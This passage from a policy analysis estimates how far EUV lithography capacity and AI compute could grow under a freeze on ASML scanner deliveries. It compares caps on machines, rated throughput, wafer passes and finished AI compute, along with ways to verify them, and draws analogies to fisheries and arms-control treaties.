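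The largest hardware step, the 1,000-watt source, may come too late to help much, because ASML's roadmap links it to faster scanners around 2031, the last year of the projection.

The next table spreads the central case over the five years in this order.

| Years after the freeze | Wafer passes | Compute, with better designs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 113 | 123 |
| 2 | 120 | 142 |
| 3 | 128 | 167 |
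| 4 | 131 | 185 |
| 5 | 132 | 203 |

Nearly nine-tenths of the growth in passes comes in the first three years. After that, new upgrades barely make up for retirements. Without another large upgrade, such as a retrofitted 1,000-watt source, passes would probably level off in the 2030s and then decline. Compute keeps growing as long as chip designs improve.

### What ASML would otherwise deliver

ASML has raised its plans repeatedly during 2026. In April it planned at least 60 Low-NA scanners for 2026 and at least 80 for 2027. By July it expected to ship around 65 in 2026 and raise capacity by about 30% in 2027, and it was studying a further 30% increase for 2028. Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) puts the resulting totals at about 85 scanners in 2027 and 110 in 2028. Fouquet said on the call that ASML could reach both figures in its existing buildings.

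By October, Fouquet had said that the two planned increases of 30% would not meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to build more, especially from 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that construction of a second large campus in Eindhoven began on 8 September.

In March, Patel expected slower growth, with 80 scanners in 2027 and a little over 100 a year by the end of the decade, but still projected a fleet of about 700 by 2030. ASML's current plans would lead to a larger fleet, as the next table shows. The table assumes that shipments stay at 110 a year after 2028 and that nobody retires or upgrades a scanner. Capacity is for a dose of 60 mJ/cm² and assumes that ASML delivers 3800Es in 2027 and the faster 3800F from 2028.

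| End of year | Shipped that year | Fleet | Capacity in passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 65 | 385 | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 85 | 470 | 1.3 |
| 2028 | 110 | 580 | 1.7 |
| 2029 | 110 | 690 | 2.2 |
| 2030 | 110 | 800 | 2.6 |
| 2031 | 110 | 910 | 3.1 |

On these assumptions, new scanners alone would triple capacity in five years. Improvements to the existing machines would raise the total to about 3.4 times the 2026 level, compared with 1.32 times under a freeze. A freeze would leave the world with about 40% of the passes it could otherwise make in 2031. This assumes that, without a freeze, chipmakers could house and supply 910 scanners. The proportion is similar for compute, because chip designs would improve in both cases.

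### A later freeze and buying ahead of it

Delaying the freeze by a year, to the end of 2027, would add 29% to capacity, almost as much as five years of improvements to a frozen fleet would add in the central case. Another year's delay would add 34% more. Later machines also have faster stages, so they could make better use of brighter sources.

Chipmakers would try to buy as many scanners as possible before a cap took effect. Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that some customers have already asked about placing orders for 2029 and 2030. But ASML can't meet current demand, so a rush of new orders would produce few extra machines at first. If a year's warning let ASML exceed its 2027 plan by 10%, the eight or nine extra scanners would raise capacity by about 2%.

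The length of the warning matters more. If a cap were announced at the end of 2026 and took effect two years later, ASML could deliver 195 scanners in the meantime, even if it built none beyond its current plans. Capacity at the freeze would then be 1.7 times as high as with an immediate stop.

Owners might also accept machines they had no room to install. Patel says ASML takes each scanner apart, flies it to the customer on many planes and reassembles it there, which takes many months. If half of the scanners delivered in 2027 were still in crates when a freeze began at the end of that year, installing them later would raise the working fleet's capacity by about 13%. Stockpiling spare light sources, collectors and optics would also help owners upgrade old scanners and keep them running.

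### AI's share of the passes

AI chip production can grow without an increase in total output if fabs make fewer chips for phones and PCs. Patel said in March that Apple had used the vast majority of TSMC's 3 nm capacity a year earlier and was moving to 2 nm. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of 3 nm output in 2027.

AI's share of all EUV passes is much smaller. Patel expected about 20 gigawatts of new data centre capacity in the United States in 2026. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, that would occupy 70 scanners, or about a fifth of the fleet. The estimate is rough because many of those data centres use chips older than Rubin, and because other countries are building data centres too. A worldwide share of about a quarter is plausible.

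If that share rose from 25% to 75%, AI would get three times as many passes from the same fleet. In the central case, all the technical improvements combined would also double compute output over five years, so annual production of AI compute would be about six times as high. Reallocation would contribute more to that increase than the technical improvements.

Far more capacity could move to AI if buyers were willing to pay enough. Patel thinks little is left to shift, because NVIDIA is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix, but a company can be the largest customer without buying most of the output. His estimate that 700 scanners could supply 200 gigawatts a year assumes that AI gets all of them, which he acknowledges it won't.

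Fabs also have reasons to keep other customers. According to Patel, TSMC prefers to allocate wafers to CPUs over AI accelerators because it expects CPU sales to grow more steadily. Some older scanners also print products that fabs couldn't easily replace with AI processors.

A frozen fleet would intensify competition for chips. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants a gigawatt of new capacity every week by 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. That would take a quarter of the fleet Patel forecasts for 2030, but nearly half of a fleet frozen at 385 scanners if neither the scanners nor the chips improved.

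### Other limits on output

More EUV passes raise output only if the fab's other equipment has enough capacity, and cleanroom space is the most likely limit in the first years after a freeze. Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build. Memory makers are planning several very large fabs, but ASML expects these to open in phases over the coming years. A freeze would later ease the shortage of cleanroom space, because fabs designed for new EUV scanners could use that space for etching, deposition and DUV machines instead.

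DUV lithography probably wouldn't limit growth in the central case. If the whole fleet made chips in the proportions of Patel's gigawatt, it would supply about 6.7 million logic wafers a year. With 50 DUV layers on each, producing 32% more wafers would take about 107 million extra exposures. At 200 wafers an hour and 90% uptime, that would require 68 DUV scanners. DRAM would need more, but ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners in 2026. It plans 30% more capacity for these machines in 2027, when new models will reach 330 wafers an hour. DUV would be a much tighter limit if a rule also covered DUV scanners.

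Memory and packaging could limit AI chip output even when there are enough logic wafers. Memory makers told ASML that they expected shortages to last beyond 2026 despite large expansion plans. If TSMC's scanners improved faster than the memory makers' scanners, there would be no DRAM for the extra AI processors. Advanced packaging is easier to expand because, as Patel explains, it is much simpler than making the chips.

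These limits would delay some of the growth rather than remove it. Owners could still upgrade their scanners during the first two years and use the extra speed once new cleanrooms opened.

### Why growth might be close to zero

A sceptic could argue that owners will have used most of the easy gains before a freeze begins. The chip shortage already gives them a strong reason to buy upgrades and run scanners around the clock, and ASML's upgrade sales have exceeded its forecasts for three quarters in a row. A later freeze would leave even less room for improvement. Output per scanner also barely rose in 2022, even though the average machine became faster and more reliable.

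This is a good reason to expect slower growth than in the past, but the low case requires several things to go wrong at once. Upgrades have to add little light, finer features have to cancel every gain from resists and pellicles, idle time can't fall, and scanners have to wear out ten times as fast as the PAS 5500. If the factors varied independently, passes would more likely grow by 14 to 64% over five years. Weak demand may explain much of the slowdown in 2022, and demand is unlikely to be weak again under a cap while AI companies are short of chips. The upgrades that ASML plans for 2027 and 2028 would also give owners new room to improve.

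### Why growth might be several-fold

The case for faster growth is that ASML, if it couldn't sell new scanners, could turn its engineers and light-source production to upgrading the installed fleet, whose owners would pay almost any price for more output. At the doses that fabs probably use, existing stages could handle up to 75% more wafers if they had enough light. Chip designers would also be under pressure to use fewer EUV passes, and AI companies could outbid phone makers for wafers. In the high case, total compute grows fivefold, and AI compute would grow fifteenfold if AI's share also tripled.

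Each of these steps is possible, but several run against current practice. The new source would have to fit older machines, and their optics would have to withstand the heat. Memory makers would have to return to DUV for some layers, although they are now moving from DUV to EUV. AI processors would have to improve by 25% a year without relying on shorter number formats or running short of power. The central case, in which compute doubles, requires no such departures from current practice, so it is a better basis for planning than either extreme.

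## Tool count, rated throughput or wafer passes as the quantity capped

A delivery cap leaves room for growth because it limits only one factor in the capacity equation, the number of scanners. Governments could instead limit a quantity closer to the finished chips. There are five main candidates:

- Deliveries are the new EUV scanners that ASML ships to customers in a year.
- Scanners in service are all the EUV scanners installed at customers' sites and able to run, whether or not they are exposing wafers.
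- Total rated throughput is the sum of every installed scanner's wafers per hour, measured in its present configuration at 30 mJ/cm² and 96 fields per wafer.
- Wafer passes a year are all the exposures of whole wafers on EUV scanners, including test wafers and wafers that a fab exposes again after a mistake.
- Finished AI compute is the combined peak speed, in one stated number format, of all the AI processors that packaging plants complete in a year.

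Limits on the later quantities leave fewer ways to raise output, but inspectors have to know more about a chipmaker's business to enforce them.

### Five hard cases

The table puts each limit through the same five changes. "Caught" means that the extra output counts towards the limit.

| Change | Deliveries | Scanners in service | Rated throughput | Wafer passes | AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
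| Software takes a 3800E from 220 to 230 wafers per hour | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A new resist needs 20% less light | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| A chipmaker moves from N3B (25 passes) to N3E (19) | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| ASML swaps an old 3400B for a new 3800F | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Idle scanners go back to work | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught |

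A limit on scanners in service is looser than a delivery cap because chipmakers can still replace old scanners with new ones. A 3800F has 2.3 times the rated throughput of a 3400B, and roughly 2.7 times its throughput at 60 mJ/cm². Replacing the hundred or so 3400Bs and 3400Cs one for one with 3800Fs would raise the fleet's capacity at that dose by about 23%.

The next table uses the central projection for a freeze at the end of 2026 to show how much the compute that fabs add each year could grow in five years under each limit. The second row assumes owners swap those hundred machines. The third assumes they can still use better resists and fill idle hours, which raises passes by 19%.

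| Quantity limited | All compute | AI compute, if AI's share of passes rises from 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries (none allowed) | × 2.0 | × 6 |
| Scanners in service | × 2.5 | × 7.5 |
| Total rated throughput | × 1.8 | × 5.5 |
| Wafer passes | × 1.5 | × 4.6 |
| Finished AI compute | not limited | × 1.0 |

Even a strict limit on wafer passes would let AI compute grow more than fourfold, because chipmakers could move passes from phone and PC chips to AI chips. Only a limit on AI chips themselves would prevent that shift.

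### Limits on the number of machines

The case for a delivery cap is that fabs can't make leading-edge chips in volume without EUV scanners, which only ASML makes. ASML (2024) confirms that its EUV sales need export licences, so governments can already block them. The machines are also hard to smuggle because each one fills several cargo planes. These points are sound, but the case also depends on output being determined mainly by the number of machines, which the projected doubling of compute contradicts.

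Owners could also try to build a scanner from spare parts, since ASML ships each machine in modules. A rule could prevent this by treating every new set of projection optics as a new scanner. Zeiss makes the optics in small numbers, and they seldom need replacing.

A limit on scanners in service would let owners replace a machine that wears out. Replacements would keep some orders going to the makers of optics and stages, which might leave the business if orders stopped completely. But the replacement would be faster. Governments could require it to have the same rating as the old machine, which would limit throughput as well as the number of machines.

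Inspectors could enforce either limit by visiting a few dozen buildings, while learning almost nothing about what a fab prints. Both limits would affect every kind of advanced chip and would reward ASML and its customers for getting more out of each machine, which is how they have raised output since 2019.

### Limits on rated throughput

ASML specifies the throughput of each model and supplies the upgrades that raise it, so a regulator could calculate total rated throughput from a list of installed machines and their upgrades. This takes little more work than counting scanners, and capping the total rather than the number of machines removes the advantage of swapping an old machine for a faster one.

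The weak point of a cap on rated throughput is that the rating depends on the exposure dose. ASML originally rated the 3400B at a dose of 20 mJ/cm². At today's 30 mJ/cm², the rating would be a quarter lower, so an owner free to choose the dose could lower a machine's rating on paper. A treaty would have to specify the dose and the number of fields, and inspectors would have to watch the test.

Testing only at 30 mJ/cm² would still miss some upgrades. If an owner fitted a 1,000-watt source to a 3800E and used software to hold the machine to 220 wafers per hour, its rating would stay the same, but its throughput at 60 mJ/cm² would rise by about half. Testing each machine at both doses would reveal the increase.

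Swaps would also bring a small gain. An owner would have to retire 2.3 of the 3400Bs to make room for one 3800F under the limit. At 60 mJ/cm², the new machine would expose about 15% more wafers than the ones it replaced did together, because it loses less speed at high doses.

A cap on rated throughput rewards owners for lowering doses, buying clearer pellicles and running scanners for more hours, since none of these changes the rating. Some fabs might accept more defects in order to use lower doses. Regulators could rate each scanner at the doses its fab uses, but fabs guard that data closely. If chipmakers had to disclose such sensitive data, counting wafer passes would be simpler.

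### Limits on wafer passes

The case for a pass limit has four premises:

1. Chipmakers can't make leading AI chips without EUV passes.
2. Every scanner keeps a record of the wafers it exposes.
3. Inspectors can check that record against evidence the owner doesn't control.
4. Compute per pass grows slowly enough for the limit to stay useful.

If all four hold, owners can upgrade their machines as they like, because every extra pass counts.

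The first premise is true of current products but not of every possible one. Chipmakers could return to 7 nm for logic or print more DRAM layers with DUV, although the extra cleanroom space and electricity would slow them down. High-NA scanners could also let them produce more under a cap on wafer passes, since one High-NA pass can replace three Low-NA passes. Regulators could prevent this by counting each High-NA pass as three.

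The fourth premise is uncertain. Compute per pass grows by about 9% a year in the central projection, 5% in the low case and 22% in the high case. At 22% a year, a fixed number of passes would supply 2.7 times as much compute after five years.

Pass counts are also more commercially sensitive than machine counts. Anyone who knew how many wafers a fab starts could use them to work out how many EUV layers its process has, which TSMC doesn't publish. Competitors could tell from weekly figures when a fab had lost a customer. An inspectorate could receive the figures for each machine and publish only the world total, as ASML did until early 2023.

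The burden on other products is a harder problem. Roughly three-quarters of passes are probably used for chips that are not for AI data centres. If all chips shared one limit, AI companies could outbid phone makers for passes, so the policy might hurt ordinary buyers more than AI developers. A separate allowance for AI would avoid this, but inspectors would have to track each wafer to its final product. That is especially difficult for DRAM, which can end up in a laptop or a data centre.

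A pass limit gives chipmakers a reason to get more compute from each exposure, through better yields, chiplets and designs with fewer EUV layers. It could also reverse the incentive to lower doses. A fab with scanner time to spare could expose each wafer for longer to reduce random defects and get more good dies from the same number of passes.

### Limits on finished AI compute

A limit on AI compute covers all five hard cases without restricting phones and PCs. It requires inspectors to recognize an AI chip and agree on its speed. Recognition looks feasible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests looking for large amounts of HBM and circuits built for matrix arithmetic.

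Agreeing on a measure of speed is harder. Rubin is almost nine times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a limit on 16-bit speed would allow almost unlimited growth in 4-bit speed. Designers could also improve whatever the rating leaves out, such as memory bandwidth and the links between chips. Patel's comparison of Blackwell with Hopper suggests these gains can be large.

US export controls on memory chips have already had this problem. They used to define advanced DRAM by an 18 nm threshold for half-pitch, a measure of how closely a chip's features repeat. Manufacturers could greatly increase memory density without crossing that threshold, by using more compact cells or stacking them, so the US Commerce Department switched to cell area and memory density (Federal Register, 2024). A limit on AI compute would probably need similar revisions every few years.

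Sellers could also ship processors with some cores switched off and unlock them later, so inspectors would have to rate each chip with every working core enabled. They would also need to see test results and packaging records, which reveal two of the industry's most valuable secrets, yields and the size of each customer's orders.

### What scanner logs and service records could show

ASML has already collected the data needed for a limit on wafer passes, at least for much of the fleet. Maas and colleagues reported how many scanners had exposed more than half a million wafers in a year, which requires a count for each machine. The company's service records should also list the parts and software its engineers have installed.

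Inspectors could compare the reported passes with the number of pulses the light source fires. At 60,000 droplets per second, a 3800E uses about a million pulses to expose one wafer at 60 mJ/cm² and half a million at 30. A machine that makes 591,300 passes a year would fire about 590 billion pulses at the higher dose or 300 billion at the lower one.

This check depends on knowing the dose. An owner who used 30 mJ/cm² but claimed 60 could report half the true number of passes, and the pulse count would still match. Inspectors could take random wafers and measure how much light the resist needs.

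Other evidence is less precise but harder to fake. An idle scanner in an energy-saving mode like TSMC's draws much less power, so an inspector's own electricity meter could distinguish long idle periods from production. Orders for droplet generators also indicate operating hours. A busy scanner uses about 11 a year, so an owner who claimed that it stood idle would have to explain the orders.

The owner has the most opportunity to falsify records, because it controls the fab's network and production software. It could disconnect a scanner or delete entries. It could also label production wafers as tests, so a pass limit should include test wafers. ASML writes the scanner's software and might be tempted to help its best customers. A government could order either company to lie. False figures would be easiest to detect if ASML, the owner and the inspectors each kept their own records.

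Inspecting EUV machines would be a smaller operation than nuclear inspection, which MIRI's team says covers more than 700 declared facilities, with over 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. The EUV fleet would have about 385 machines at a few dozen sites at the end of 2026. Inspectors could seal idle scanners and fit tamper-resistant counters to the rest, which would reveal less than cameras in a chipmaker's cleanroom.

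### Whether governments can license upgrades, parts and service

The Netherlands already requires licences for upgrades to some DUV scanners. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), a regulation in the Dutch official gazette, covers equipment designed to increase the number of wafers these scanners process per hour by at least 1%. It also covers specially designed parts, the software and technology needed to use the scanners, and EUV pellicles. Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) keeps the 1% rule and replaces the Dutch control on pellicles with an EU-wide one.

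The same 1% threshold for EUV would cover the 3800E's step from 220 to 230 wafers per hour, a gain of 4.5%. But five upgrades of 0.9% each would add up to about the same gain without any of them reaching the threshold. The rule would have to compare each machine with its performance on the day the cap began.

Replacement parts raise a similar difficulty. Even an identical new collector makes a scanner faster, because the old one had lost reflectivity. Officials could license replacements that restore a machine's original speed and refuse those that raise it further, but they would need ASML's technical data to tell the two apart.

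Governments can restrict software even though it can be delivered without a physical shipment. In September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry said that ASML needed a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines already in China, according to AJOT's *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says*. US rules treat software keys like the hardware or software they unlock, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains. These controls matter if a scanner is delivered with spare throughput that a software key can unlock.

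The 2024 US rule also offers a model for reporting. One of its licence exceptions, for certain fabs that make less advanced chips, requires exporters to give 45 days' notice before shipping. They must then report the installation of chipmaking equipment within 30 days and confirm each year that the fab isn't using it for advanced chips. The rule also warns suppliers to investigate if a customer asks them to service or upgrade a machine altered for more advanced work.

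Licences can be withdrawn if circumstances change. Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023) lists false information, broken conditions and security policy as grounds. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) reports that the Dutch government partly revoked a licence for two DUV models, affecting a few customers in China.

These rules have gaps that matter more for a worldwide cap than for controls on China. According to Baker McKenzie (2023), the 2023 Dutch rule didn't cover transfers to other EU countries. A similar exemption under a cap would leave out imec's scanners in Belgium and Intel's in Ireland. The light source comes from San Diego and many pellicles come from Asia, so the United States, Japan and South Korea would need matching controls. A fab in Taiwan needs no export licence to change its resist recipe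 or run its scanners at weekends.

A complete ban on service would be far harsher than requiring a licence for upgrades. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban the servicing of immersion DUV scanners in China. Huxiu's *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026) reports that the bill's definition of service includes remote support, calibration, repair, software updates, training and process adjustments. The bill would give US allies 150 days to adopt similar rules, after which the United States could act alone.

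The Dutch government has formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and economic risks (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. Dassen argues that it would speed up China's development of rival technology (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). ASML has an interest in defeating the bill. But a cap on EUV upgrades would restrict sales to Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so it would need much broader agreement than current controls on China.

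Huxiu also reports Fouquet's warning that other technicians could take over maintenance of the Chinese machines, and that the West would then permanently lose its influence over them. EUV scanners would be harder to maintain without ASML, but if its engineers stopped visiting, inspectors would lose their best independent record of what each machine was doing. Licensing ASML to service the machines is therefore more useful than banning service, at least while owners cooperate.

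### A limit that falls each year

Governments could offset efficiency gains by lowering the limit over time. In the central projection, a pass limit would have to fall by about 8% a year to keep total compute production constant, leaving 65% of the original passes after five years. A delivery cap can't be lowered further once deliveries have stopped, so to keep compute production constant, owners would have to retire about 13% of their capacity each year, or roughly 50 average scanners in the first year.

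A schedule fixed in advance is easy to plan for but may turn out wrong. If passes fell by 8% a year and compute per pass grew at the high rate of 22%, compute production would still rise by about 75% in five years. At the low rate of 5%, it would fall by 17%. Regulators could instead adjust the limit each year to measured progress, but chipmakers would then have a reason to delay or hide improvements.

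Lowering a common pass limit is a poor way to stop production from shifting to AI. If AI's share of passes rose from 25% to 75%, holding AI compute constant would require cutting all passes to about 22% of the original number. Other products would get only 5% of the original passes, compared with 75% before. A separate limit on AI chips would avoid most of that loss.

Offsetting better algorithms would require much larger cuts. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower limits on computation as algorithms improve. MIRI's team cites an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. To offset that, the compute in use would have to fall by two-thirds every year, which limits on chip production alone cannot achieve if existing chips keep running. The team therefore also proposes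 restricting research and limiting individual training runs.

### Fishing boats and missile launchers

Fisheries have long had limits on the number of machines. When a government restricts how many boats may fish, owners buy stronger engines, better nets, sonar and satellite navigation. Fisheries scientists commonly estimate that a vessel's catching power grows by 2 to 4% a year. At 3%, a fleet of constant size can catch 80% more fish after 20 years with the same effort.

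British Columbia's salmon fishery had several versions of this problem. Canada began limiting the number of licensed boats in 1969, and owners replaced small boats with larger ones. The government then required a new boat to have no more tonnage than the one it replaced, so owners combined the tonnage of several small boats into one large, more effective vessel. Under a limit on rated throughput, a chipmaker could do much the same by replacing several 3400Bs with one 3800F.

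Many fisheries now limit the catch itself, which is closer to a limit on wafer passes. Boats can improve without pushing the catch over the limit, but crews may throw away small fish to fill their quota with more valuable ones. Chipmakers would have a similar reason to use scarce passes for AI processors instead of cheaper chips. A cap on passes also has a problem that a catch limit doesn't, because each pass supplies more compute every year.

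Arms control offers a second test. SALT I, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles. Each country could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads on each missile. Both then put more warheads on their missiles. By 1975, 550 of the 1,000 American Minuteman launchers held missiles with three warheads and the rest held missiles with one, for a total of 2,100 warheads. American submarines received Poseidon missiles, which typically carried about ten warheads each.

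The negotiators chose a quantity they could verify, and the launcher limit held. It failed to restrain the number of warheads because it didn't cover warheads per launcher, which both sides were already increasing. A freeze on EUV scanners would start in a similar position, because ASML already plans its next upgrades for 2027 and 2028.

Later agreements also counted warheads. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It assigned each type of missile a warhead count, much as a throughput limit would assign each scanner model a rating. Inspectors could then check that selected missiles carried no more than that number. MIRI's team notes that inspectors made hundreds of visits in the treaty's first few years. Moving from launcher counts to this system took almost two decades, so if negotiators expect rapid upgrades, they should agree from the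 start to limit more than the number of machines.

A limit on wafer passes would need continuous records, whereas occasional inspections can be enough for a limit on missile warheads. Warheads stay on a missile until someone removes them, but a scanner makes more than a thousand passes a day, and inspectors can't reconstruct a year of production from one visit.

### What published proposals say about lithography

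MIRI's November 2025 draft is one of the most detailed proposals, but it doesn't define a limit on EUV scanners. It mentions them only as an input that inspectors should monitor, along with the production of logic chips and HBM. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares the agreement to nuclear nonproliferation treaties. The agreement's central limits apply to the computation used in training runs and to large groups of chips outside monitored facilities.

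The draft does restrict equipment transfers. Sales of AI chips between member countries would normally go ahead, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of an executive council. Members would normally refuse to sell either to non-members. A stricter rule for equipment makes sense because a scanner can produce chips for decades, while an AI chip lasts only a few years.

Another clause lets the council limit the total annual production of AI chips to a level that allows replacements and modest growth but not stockpiling. This comes closest to a cap on finished AI compute, but the clause doesn't specify whether the limit applies to the number of chips or their total computing power. The choice matters because one generation of chips can be several times as fast as the last. Elsewhere the draft measures groups of chips in equivalents of NVIDIA's H100, and the limit could use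 the same unit.

The transfer rule does not restrict members from trading equipment used to make advanced non-AI chips, but an EUV scanner that prints those chips can also print AI chips. An annex would therefore have to treat every EUV scanner as AI equipment. It would also have to specify whether a software upgrade counts as a transfer.

Maheshwari and Barten's proposal restricts who can buy machines rather than capping a quantity. Van Gerven writes that their main target is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Existing owners could still upgrade their machines.

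*The Lithography Loophole*, a report from the American think tank AEI, comes closer to proposing a performance limit. It recommends controlling chipmaking tools based on their technical capabilities and restricting service on DUV machines in China. It aims to slow only China, so it sets no global total. But combining performance thresholds with service controls, as it does, would suit an EUV cap better than a list of model names, which ASML could make obsolete with its next upgrade.
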